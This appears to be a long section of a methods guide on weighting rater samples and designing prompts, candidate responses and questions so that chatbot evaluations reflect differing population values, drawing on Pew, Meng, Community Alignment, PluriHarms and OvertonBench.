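Many survey researchers trim very large weights to a maximum, which reduces random error but adds some bias. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only 20 of 1,000 raters, so each of those raters has a weight of 5. Capping the weight at 3 raises the effective sample size from 754 to 916, but the group then counts for only 6% of the result. If 80% of the group and 50% of everyone else prefer A, the estimate falls from 53% to 51.9%, while the margin of error shrinks only from 3.6 to 3.2 points.

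Trimming weights is more of a concern in a test of pluralism than in an ordinary poll, because the largest weights belong to people from groups that the pool under-represents. Builders who trim should report the cap and each group's share of the result before and after trimming.

### Raking several traits at once

Post-stratification fails when there are many traits, because some combinations have one rater or none. Raking avoids this by matching one trait at a time. It adjusts the weights until the first trait matches its population total, then does the same for each of the others. Each adjustment usually shifts the earlier traits slightly, so the procedure repeats until every trait matches. Pew Research Center and many other pollsters use raking as their standard method.

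Suppose 55% of a population attend religious services and 40% have a degree, but 30% of the 1,000 raters attend and 60% have a degree. The table shows how the weighted number of people in each combination of attendance and degree status changes.

| | Raters | After adjusting attendance | After adjusting education | Final | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend, degree | 150 | 275 | 195 | 185 | 1.23 |
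| Attend, no degree | 150 | 275 | 379 | 365 | 2.43 |
| Do not attend, degree | 450 | 289 | 205 | 215 | 0.48 |
| Do not attend, no degree | 250 | 161 | 221 | 235 | 0.94 |

Adjusting education raises the share of attenders to 57.4%, and a few more rounds bring it back to 55%. The effective sample size is about 695.

Raking needs only the total for each trait, so the totals can come from different surveys. But it doesn't ensure that combinations of traits match the population. In this pool, attenders are less likely than others to have a degree, and raking preserves that pattern. If the two traits are unrelated in the population, there should be 220 attenders with a degree, not 185. When the population total for an important combination is available, the builder can rake to that as well. Pew's researchers did this for each pair of demographic traits.

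### Estimates for small groups

Neither method helps much with a group that has only 15 raters. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) makes better use of them by borrowing information from everyone else. The builder first fits a model that predicts a person's answer from their traits. The model then estimates the share who prefer A in each combination of traits, θ_c, and the builder averages these estimates using the number of people in each combination, N_c:

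estimate = Σ(N_c × θ_c) / ΣN_c

The model pulls each group's result towards what its other traits would predict, and it pulls small groups hardest. In a simplified version, the group's own result gets a share k of the weight and the prediction gets the rest:

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of raters in the group, σ is the standard deviation of individual answers (about 0.5 for a choice between two responses), and τ is how much groups typically differ from their predictions. Suppose τ is 0.1, the prediction is 50%, and 12 of the group's 15 raters (80%) prefer A. Then k is 0.375 and the estimate is 61%. With 150 raters and the same 80% support, the estimate would be 76%.

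This caution is sensible if the 80% was a fluke. But if the group really is distinctive, MRP understates the very difference that a test of pluralism is meant to detect. A builder who uses MRP should therefore report the group's raw result and number of raters next to the estimate.

MRP also requires population counts for every combination of traits and a separate regression model for each question, so an evaluation with 60 prompts needs 60 regression models or one large one that covers them all. The method is most attractive when there is one main result, such as which of two AI models people prefer overall.

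### Pew's test of weighting on opt-in samples

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) measured how much weighting improves opt-in data. They used more than 30,000 interviews that three vendors had collected for Pew Research Center in 2016 with demographic quotas. From these they repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people, weighted each sample, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys. One set of weights used age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. A second added party, ideology, voter registration and whether people identified as evangelical Christians.

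The study compared raking, propensity weighting, matching, and combinations of the three. Matching starts with a template of 1,500 people who together resemble the population, finds the most similar opt-in respondent for each, and discards the rest.

| Average error, in percentage points | 2,000 interviews | 8,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 | 7.7 |
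| Raking on demographics and politics | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Matching on demographics and politics | 7.3 | 6.0 |

The best result of any method was an average error of 6 points, so weighting removed only about 30% of the bias. Adding the political traits reduced the error by 1.4 points on average, while no complex method beat raking by more than 0.3. Quadrupling the sample did nothing for raking except make its wrong answers look more certain. The margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5 while the average error stayed at 6.3. (The 0.5 is probably too low, since quadrupling a sample normally halves the margin. Samples of 8,000 drawn from the same 10,000 people mostly overlap, so they vary less than fresh samples would.)

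Weighting helped most when it used traits closely related to the question. On political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weights, and Pew Research Center reports that demographic weights reduced it by only 2.9 points. Adding political traits to the weights brought the error down to 10.6 points. The samples contained too many registered voters, and correcting that also removed much of the excess of people who said they had voted. Some of the remaining error may come from people who falsely claimed to have voted, which weights can't fix.

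Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The respondents were more educated than the public but poorer. Demographic weights gave more influence to people with less education, who tend to have lower incomes, so the weighted sample became even poorer. A rater pool could have the same problem. If a platform attracts educated people who are unusually secular, giving more weight to its less educated members will not necessarily increase the share of religious views.

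Most of the benchmarks covered behaviour and circumstances, not values. Attitude questions usually had no right answer to compare with, but the researchers could see how much adding political traits to the weights changed the results. Support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health-care law, fell from 51% to 46%, and support for legalizing marijuana fell from 61% to 58%. The share who said the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests stayed at 72%. Leaving politics out of the weights would therefore probably do the most harm on prompts about party-political issues.

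The interviews are ten years old and come from only three vendors, so the 30% figure may not apply to every pool. But an earlier comparison by other researchers reached a similar conclusion. In *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, MacInnis and Krosnick (2019) checked surveys from 2012 against about 40 benchmarks. Opt-in samples were the least accurate, even after post-stratification on demographics.

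### Why a bigger sample does not remove bias

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. It holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people report their answers truthfully:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers and whether they are in the sample. If people who prefer A are exactly as likely to take part as people who prefer B, both ρ and the error are 0. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to 0, but nothing keeps it there when people volunteer.

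For a choice between two responses, the formula simplifies to

error = p(1 − p) × (r_A − r_B) / f

where p is the true share who prefer A, and r_A and r_B are the proportions of each side who take part. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose half of eligible voters support Donald Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answer a poll. That would be about 2.3 million answers, and the poll would put Trump's support at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. The nominal margin of error would be 0.06 points. A random sample of 400 people is typically off by about as much, so the 2.3 million answers are worth 400.

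The correlation in this example is only −0.005, about the size that Meng estimated from a large survey taken around the real election. Few people would notice a difference in participation of one person in a thousand.

The simplified formula also explains why quadrupling the sample did not help in Pew's test. If a pollster recruits four times as many people in the same way, 3.8% of Trump supporters and 4.2% of others take part. The gap between these rates is four times as large, but so is f, so the error is still 2.5 points.

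Meng points out that no one can calculate ρ from the sample, because everyone in it took part. Estimating it requires outside information, such as an election result. Weights can reduce ρ, but they also enlarge the middle term of the formula, which becomes √((1 − f + CV²) / f). In the attendance example, that term grows by about 15%, so the weights have to reduce the correlation by at least 13% to reduce the error. They reduce it by much more than that even when attenders really support A at 80%, and the error shrinks from 13.1 points to 5.5.

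### The vaccine surveys

In 2021, several organizations surveyed Americans about whether they had been vaccinated while the government counted vaccinations, which allowed an unusually good test of these ideas. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki et al., 2021) compared three of the surveys with the official count.

| | Responses | Main weighting traits | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
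|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, state, education, ethnicity | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, education, ethnicity, income, region, party | 4 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to fewer than 10 from a random sample. Kish's formula still gave an effective sample size of well over 150,000 a week, because it measures only the precision lost through unequal weights.

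Leaving traits out of the weighting explains some of the error. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of US adults but 21% of the Facebook survey's weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. However, the Household Pulse weighted on education and ethnicity, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

Bradley and colleagues then reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender. Its overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points. Most of Axios-Ipsos' advantage must therefore have come from its source, Ipsos' address-based KnowledgePanel. The comparison is imperfect because Axios-Ipsos also worded its question differently. Small surveys can be inaccurate too, and two of three others the researchers checked missed the official figure.

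The errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May. This matters to a developer who returns to the same pool every few months to see whether a new model suits people better. The pool's bias can change even if its members don't, so part of an apparent improvement could be due to that change.

### Combining a small good sample with a large poor one

A builder who already has thousands of opt-in ratings can add a small probability sample. Sen and Lahiri review a formula from earlier research for averaging the two. The opt-in result gets this share of the weight:

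v₁ / (b² + v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ is the variance of the probability sample's estimate, v₂ is that of the opt-in estimate, and b is the opt-in sample's bias. Suppose 400 randomly selected people and 5,000 volunteers compare the same two responses, and the volunteers' result is 6 points off. In squared percentage points, v₁ is 6.25, v₂ is 0.5 and b² is 36. The 5,000 volunteers then get 15% of the weight, and the typical error falls only from 2.5 points to 2.3.

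The volunteers' answers would be more useful if the builder could first subtract their bias, as Sen and Lahiri propose, but that requires a good estimate of the bias from another source. Sen and Lahiri also stress that standard weighting methods assume people answer truthfully. Weights change how much a bogus respondent counts but cannot correct the answers.

### People missing altogether

Weighting can't correct for a group with no members in the sample, because P_g / S_g would divide by zero. This is a practical problem in much of the world. Nine online surveys in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru in 2020 and 2021 differed from census figures by almost 9 points on average, mostly because they included too many affluent people. Raking on gender, age, education and region improved some samples and made others worse, with no statistically significant difference overall.

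In some of these countries, the survey company's panel had nobody in the lowest category of education. About a third of people in the average Latin American country did not use the internet in 2020, so the company could not have recruited them online. Researchers usually merge the empty category with the next one up. The weighted sample then looks complete, but people who finished primary school represent people who never attended it. The two groups could respond quite differently to a chatbot's advice on vaccines or bank loans.

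Selecting panel members to match individual people in the census worked slightly better, reducing the average error on a set of benchmark questions in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico from 8.7 points to 7.2. But fieldwork took about six weeks instead of one or two, and some kinds of people never replied. For an evaluation that claims to cover a whole country in the region, interviewing some people offline is a better use of money than developing more elaborate weights.

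### Weighting the ratings that train a model

Weights can also correct a dataset before a developer trains a model on it. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by copying ratings from under-represented groups. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), starts with the post-stratification weights, P_g / S_g, multiplies them by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each rating that many times. In the attendance example, attenders' weights are 2.9 times everyone else's, so each attender's rating would appear three times and all other ratings once. Attenders would then supply 55.5% of the ratings, close to the target of 54.9%.

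To test the method, the researchers started from 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. They invented two types of rater, a strict type that was more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and a lenient type that was less likely. The difference from the average ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. Each type made up half the population. A representative dataset had six ratings of each type per tweet, and a skewed one had six lenient ratings and three strict ones. PAIR copied each of the three strict ratings once, giving six of each type.

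For offensive language, PAIR repaired the model's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive matched the share of raters who called it offensive. As the differences between the two types of rater grew, models trained on the skewed data became less well calibrated, while those trained on the repaired data stayed about as well calibrated as models trained on representative data.

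There was no clear gain in F1, a standard score for yes-or-no predictions that balances missed cases against false alarms. If 70% of people find a tweet offensive, a model that predicts 60% is 10 points off but still gives the right yes-or-no answer. Someone who checked only F1 would have concluded that the rater pool's make-up did not matter. Calibration is more relevant to distributional pluralism.

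PAIR did not help with hate speech, which raters saw in only 16.7% of cases. Over part of the range, models trained on the skewed data were better calibrated than the one trained on representative data. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the label and the way they simulated the raters. On tweets that divided raters roughly evenly, PAIR showed signs of improving the hate-speech models too. The overall result is still a reason for caution when reweighting ratings of rare harms.

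The experiment was also close to a best case for weighting. The two types differed only in how readily they called a tweet offensive, and the researchers weighted on that difference. With real raters, a builder never has a complete list of the traits that matter. No test has yet shown that PAIR can make a skewed pool of real raters represent a real population.

Copying ratings adds no new opinions. After replication, each tweet has 12 ratings from nine people, but Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of eight. Calculating the margin of error from 12 ratings would overstate the precision.

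### Which traits to record

A trait is worth weighting on if it affects both who takes part and how they answer, and if a trustworthy source shows how it is distributed in the population. For judgments of chatbots, the strongest candidates beyond the usual demographics are religious attendance and affiliation, party or ideology, voter registration as a sign of civic engagement, income, and experience with chatbots. The builder has to collect these along with the ratings, since going back to ask participants later is often impossible.

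Weighting on more detailed categories can remove bias that a crude category leaves in place. In the attendance example where weighting failed, suppose half of the population's attenders go every week. If 95% of weekly attenders and 65% of occasional attenders prefer A, support among all attenders is the true 80%. If only one in six attenders in the pool goes every week, support among the pool's attenders is 70%, as before. Weighting weekly and occasional attenders separately gives the correct overall estimate of 62%. But each weekly attender then has a weight of 5.6, and the 1,000 raters give only about as much precision as 470 equally weighted raters would.

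| Trait | Source of US totals | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, ethnicity, region, income | American Community Survey | Seldom enough alone |
| Voter registration | Current Population Survey's voting supplement | Some people misreport it |
| Religion | Religious Landscape Study, General Social Survey | Not in government surveys |
| Party and ideology | General Social Survey | Party shares change over time |
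| Experience with chatbots | A recent probability survey | Changes quickly |

Outside the United States, a census can supply the demographic totals, and the values surveys described in the previous section can supply the totals for religion and politics. Builders should copy the source's question word for word. "Do you attend services?" and "Did you attend a service last week?" produce different shares of yes answers, so weighting the answers to one question to match the shares from the other biases the results.

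It also helps to leave one trait with a known total out of the weights and use it as a check. If a builder weights on religion, education and party, the weighted share of registered voters should come close to the official figure. A large gap shows that the sample is still unrepresentative. A close match is weaker evidence, because the weighted sample could match the population on voter registration but still differ from it in its responses.

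The population totals also contain errors. An error in a group's share shifts the estimate by that error multiplied by the gap between the groups, so a total that is off by 3 points shifts the estimate in the attendance example by 0.9 points. Outdated totals can cause larger errors. The 54.9% figure for attendance comes from 2012, and if the true share had since fallen to 45%, the correct estimate would be 53.5% instead of 56.5%.

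## Choosing prompts, candidate responses and questions that let disagreement appear

Even a perfect sample can miss a difference in values if the survey gives people no way to express it. Suppose that when they tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss," 40% of a country's adults would like a reply that draws on their faith, and 60% would like a secular one. If all four candidate responses are secular, the 40% can only choose between them on tone or length, and it will look as if everyone wants the same thing. Neither weighting nor a larger sample can recover the missing preference.

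Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used this prompt to explain the problem. They then tested whether language models' responses vary enough to reveal what people want, and released a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

### The Community Alignment survey

The researchers began with about 200 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged responses that differed on four value dimensions and wrote their own ideal responses to a few other prompts. They were most divided on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values, which put reason and individual choice first. The other runs from survival values,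 which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, the environment and having a say in decisions.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matching each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. YouGov's panel members are volunteers, so the earlier cautions about opt-in samples apply. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four short responses. Two responses were curated to represent opposite ends of a value dimension, a third was curated to be balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions accounted for 70% of the prompts.

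A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. People's average scores varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly every model's average fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions at once.

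The researchers calculated the 41% without any choices of the default response, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. They left these choices out because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two responses of that kind to choose from. But this also removes the cases in which people preferred an ordinary chatbot answer, so the 41% is not the share of people whom chatbots suit. When the researchers included the default choices, human scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country remained on the survival side.

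Each person's score is also based on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. If Americans chose the default on 61% of those, five or six choices remained, or about three per dimension. If everyone picked at random among the three curated responses, and the lowest model score was 0.5 on both dimensions, about 40% of people would still score at least 0.5 on both with three choices per dimension. That is close to the reported 41%, so this figure alone doesn't establish that people hold stable, differing values. Asking some prompts twice would have shown how much of the variation was due to chance.

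The finding that models' answers cluster is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how carefully people chose. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why repeated sampling misses the same values

Builders usually produce candidate responses by giving the same prompt to one model several times, or to several models. Each response is generated independently, and a setting called temperature controls how random the word choices are. But responses that differ in wording often express the same values. When someone wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four of GPT-4o's replies began "Of course!"

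On the survey's prompts, a set of four independent responses included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. If every response has the same chance p of being traditional, the chance that a set of four includes one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

A result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. At that rate, a builder would need about 23 responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is far more than a rater can compare.

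Zhang and colleagues instead recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They did this simply by asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values".

| Sets of four that include at least one | Independent responses | Responses written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional response | 15% | 60% |
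| Survival response | 30% | 53% |

The instruction did not name the four values, so the improvement did not come from asking for traditional or survival responses directly. Still, 40% of the sets had no traditional response and 47% had no survival response.

To see whether the candidate responses affect what a model can learn, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings described earlier. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and always chose the response closest to a given value. The researchers then trained a small Llama model using direct preference optimization, which fits a model directly to chosen and rejected responses. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no change.

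| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, responses written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Asking one model for variety helped much more than drawing on 21 models, but it did not help in every test. When the researchers showed the small model ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of training it, the varied candidates did worse (43%) than the original PRISM responses (49%).

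GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels on 86% of comparisons for traditional versus secular-rational values, and 78% for survival versus self-expression. Because GPT-4o both chose the responses and scored the trained models, its errors should not favour one set of candidates much. But the experiment can't show that people with traditional values would like the trained models, or that the method reveals differences on other dimensions.

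### Checking the set of candidates

Asking a model for variety can also produce views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a diverse response can still include viewpoints that the relevant population does not support. A model asked for a traditional answer might write a caricature that traditional people would reject. Builders can test draft candidates on a small, varied group, as Zhang and colleagues did in an exploratory study that let participants describe a better response if none suited them. Adding a "none of these" option to the main survey would reveal remaining gaps.

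The number of candidates on each side can also change which response wins. Suppose 60% of people want a secular response and 40% want a religious one. If the set has two equally good secular responses and one religious one, the secular responses get 30% each and the religious one wins with 40%. Builders can avoid this by giving each position the same number of candidates, or by asking people to rank all the candidates. They should also keep the candidates similar in length and quality.

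### What the dataset contains

Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English, from 3,603 people in the same five countries. These people are separate from YouGov's 15,000. A data-labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The median person had 26 conversations with a chatbot and made 67 comparisons. In each turn, people chose among four responses from Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn, three of these were generated together and the fourth was a default response. In later turns, all four were generated together. People explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

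Its most useful feature for measuring disagreement is that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so you can't tell whether two people disagree or just asked about different things. Ten people is still a small sample, and even if they were chosen at random, the margin of error for one prompt would be about 31 percentage points.

The people in the dataset are not representative of their countries. The researchers aimed instead to match each country's users of generative AI, using national figures for ethnicity because they had none for users. They selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly fit those targets on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not match education. In the American part of that subset, 77% had completed a degree or other post-secondary course. Everyone needed some English, even to rate responses in Hindi or Portuguese,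 because the instructions were in English. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the rating software, and they made up only 8% of the full French sample.

### Everyday prompts and contested topics

The choice of prompts can determine how much disagreement an evaluation finds. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that divide people. They had a model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and used an algorithm to pick 150. The three middle levels of harm supplied 64% of the final set, but would have supplied 27% if every level had been equally common. One hundred people from Prolific then rated how harmful each prompt was, from 0 to 100, and disagreed most about prompts from the middle of the range upwards.

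This is a sensible way to study why people disagree, but the average disagreement in *PluriHarms* does not estimate disagreement in ordinary chatbot use. In separate statistical models, prompt features explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while rater traits explained 2%. Li and colleagues note that their design limits the second figure because most of the variation is between prompts.

Everyday prompts have the opposite weakness, since values might matter in only a few of a thousand requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. A model that offends a religious minority on those few would still score well on average. The shared prompts in Community Alignment have this problem because the researchers instructed the model that wrote them to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights. The researchers also asked participants to write their own prompts about something important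 to them, but these differ from person to person, which makes groups harder to compare.

Builders can oversample contested prompts, as they would people from a small group, and then weight them back to their share of actual use. Suppose contested topics make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. A builder would need to draw about 2,000 prompts at random to get 100 contested ones, but only 200 if they drew 100 contested and 100 everyday prompts separately. If an average of 35% of people dissent from the majority on contested prompts and 10% on everyday ones, the raw average across those 200 prompts is 22.5%, but the weighted average for actual use is about 11%. Both the 35% and the 11% are worth reporting, since the first measures dissent on contested prompts and the second measures it across actual use.

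To find prompts that let disagreement appear, the builder needs a record of real conversations and a rule for what counts as contested. The rule should not depend on how the model being tested performs, because the builder could then select prompts that make the model look good.

### Survey questions and chatbot responses

Survey questions are an easy source of disagreement. GlobalOpinionQA contains questions from international opinion surveys and the distribution of answers in each country. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8% of the dataset's question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. But survey designers tend to choose questions on which people differ, and a question with more possible answers is less likely to have a dominant one.

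People's answers to survey questions may not predict which chatbot responses they like. In the World Values Survey, the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions explain much of the difference between countries, partly through questions about God, abortion and national pride. In the Community Alignment survey, people within each country differed on the same dimensions, but the countries looked much alike. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Noisy scores could also have hidden some differences between countries. Either way, a developer can't assume that people in a more religious country want more religious answers to a request for travel tips.

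In the Community Alignment survey, Americans chose the default response 61% of the time and Indians only 35%. This may be the survey's largest national difference, but the main analysis left it out. Indians may like the style or values of Llama's answers less. More of them may also have clicked carelessly, which would lower their rate because random clicking selects the default 25% of the time.

The best solution is to ask the same people both survey questions about their values and questions about which responses they prefer. If those who say religion is important in their lives also choose the religious reply to the bereavement prompt, the survey question is a useful guide to preferences on that topic. If they don't, the builder should rely on the replies people choose.

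### Answers that are not settled preferences

People often answer questions they have no real opinion about. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same happens when people rate chatbots, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine the ratings.

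PRISM found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical responses to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. PRISM attributes 25 of the cases to the lack of any real preference and another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, the Kanye West answer could look balanced one day and evasive the next. PRISM selected these cases because the scores differed, so they can't show how common such instability is.

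Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters from the *PluriHarms* data reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems too high. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure apparently adds the two. Removing the inconsistent raters would then change 17 verdicts, or 11%. Removing a random half would also change some verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

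The definition of an inconsistent rater is also debatable. *PluriHarms* had nobody rate the same prompt twice, and instead compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. By that measure, someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones can look less consistent than someone who calls them all dangerous. This may partly explain why the "inconsistent" half rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average.

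### The risk of filtering, and an alternative

If less consistent people also tend to hold a certain view, filtering them out reduces that view's share of the sample. Suppose half of a population finds a response acceptable, and a filter removes 40% of the raters who hold that view but only 10% of the others. Measured support falls from 50% to 40%. Traits such as age, gender and politics barely predicted inconsistency in *PluriHarms*, so a filtered sample could keep the right demographic mix and still lose many of the more permissive raters. In other surveys, a filter might mostly remove older people who struggle with the software, or people reading in their second language.

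Repeating some questions measures inconsistency more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They say it takes 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency, which at that rate means rating roughly 190 to 400 items. That is impractical in a survey with six ratings per person. But if 500 people each answer one question again a week later, the builder can estimate average consistency, both overall and within each large group.

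The builder can then correct the results without removing anyone. Let s be the share of people whose settled preference is A, and e the chance that an answer doesn't match the person's settled preference. Then

measured share = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

Suppose 80% of two groups prefer A, but e is 5% in one group and 20% in the other. Measured support is 77% in the first group and 68% in the second, so the groups seem to differ by 9 points when their preferences are the same. Repeated questions would expose this, because the first group would give the same answer twice about 90% of the time and the second only 68%. Solving the formula for s gives

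s = (measured share − e) / (1 − 2e)

which returns 80% for both. The correction also widens the margin of error, by two-thirds when e is 20%. It assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions and that people have a preference to begin with.

People without a preference need a way to say so. Suppose 50% of adults prefer A, 20% prefer B, and 30% don't mind. If the survey forces a choice and the last group splits evenly, the result is 65% to 35%, which overstates support for B. A "no preference" option would show all three shares. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on city planning, offered people a neutral option when they compared AI-generated images and reported neutral judgments separately. Less confident people may choose this option even when they have a view, so builders should report how often each group uses it.

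### Wording, order and layout

A comparison of two responses shows which one a person chose, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that it doesn't show why, or whether they were thinking of themselves or the public good. Someone could reasonably pick one response when asked "Which response would you rather receive?" and the other when asked "Which response should a chatbot give everyone?" The builder should choose the question that matches the estimand, and can add a follow-up about how much the choice matters.

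The arrangement of questions can change the answers. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people from Prolific to five versions of a task that involved labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The tweets and definitions were identical in all five versions.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
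| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The range is about 7 points for each label, as large as many differences between demographic groups. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which produced the fewest labels, is also the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks. When people labelled all the tweets for one category before starting the other, they used each label less often when it came second, possibly because they were tired.

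Randomizing the order of prompts and candidates prevents tiredness, or a habit of choosing the first response, from consistently favouring one answer. It does not remove the effect of wording, so it is worth writing two versions of an important question and giving each to a random half of the sample. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent. Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems got average harm ratings of 80 and 65. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of individuals rated them more than 30 points apart, so an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Some people may, however, have seen real differences between the paired prompts.

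### Translation and shared meaning

Professional translators put the Community Alignment survey's prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers dropped a few that would not make sense outside the United States, such as a question about the SAT, an American college-entrance exam. Translating one set of candidates gives every country the same choices, but those choices may reflect American concerns. Writing new candidates in each language can make the candidates differ, since some of the 21 models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. If Indian and American raters then choose differently, the difference may come from the candidates instead of the raters.

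In India, half of the participants read Hindi and half read English, according to their preference. A gap between the two groups could come from the translation or from differences between the people who prefer each language. Randomly assigning bilingual people to a language would separate the two explanations, at least for them.

A question can also mean different things to different groups. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating a question won't reveal the difference, because each person can apply their own meaning consistently. Interviews that ask people how they understood the question can reveal it.

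Psychologists also use a statistical check called differential item functioning, which compares how people from different groups answer one question when they answered the others similarly. Suppose some French and Hindi readers chose the traditional response equally often on every prompt except one, where 60% of the French readers chose it but only 35% of the Hindi readers did. The Hindi version of that response may be stiff or misleading, so a bilingual reviewer should read it. The check can't find a problem that affects every prompt equally, such as a poor translation of the question asked about each one. It can also flag a real difference in values on one topic, such as caring for elderly parents, so a builder who drops every flagged prompt may remove the disagreement the evaluation was meant to find.

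## Scoring a model for each group, with the uncertainty

After collecting people's answers, a builder puts the same questions to the model and measures how far its answers are from theirs. The right formula depends on the kind of pluralism the test is meant to measure. Any formula can hide a group that the model serves badly, or make a small group look badly served just because few of its members answered.

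### Coverage and validity

Scoring Overton pluralism takes two numbers:

coverage = positions people hold that the model includes / all positions people hold

validity = positions people hold that the model includes / all positions the model includes

Suppose a survey finds five positions on car-free streets. A model lists four positions, and three of them are among the five. Its coverage is 60% (three of five) and its validity is 75% (three of four). A model that lists ten positions, including all five, has perfect coverage, but its validity is 50% because nobody in the survey holds the other five. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting both scores and counting paraphrases of one position only once.

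### The OvertonBench study

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. Of the 60 questions in its benchmark, OvertonBench, 15 concern US political disputes such as gun control, and 45 come from PRISM and cover broader values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

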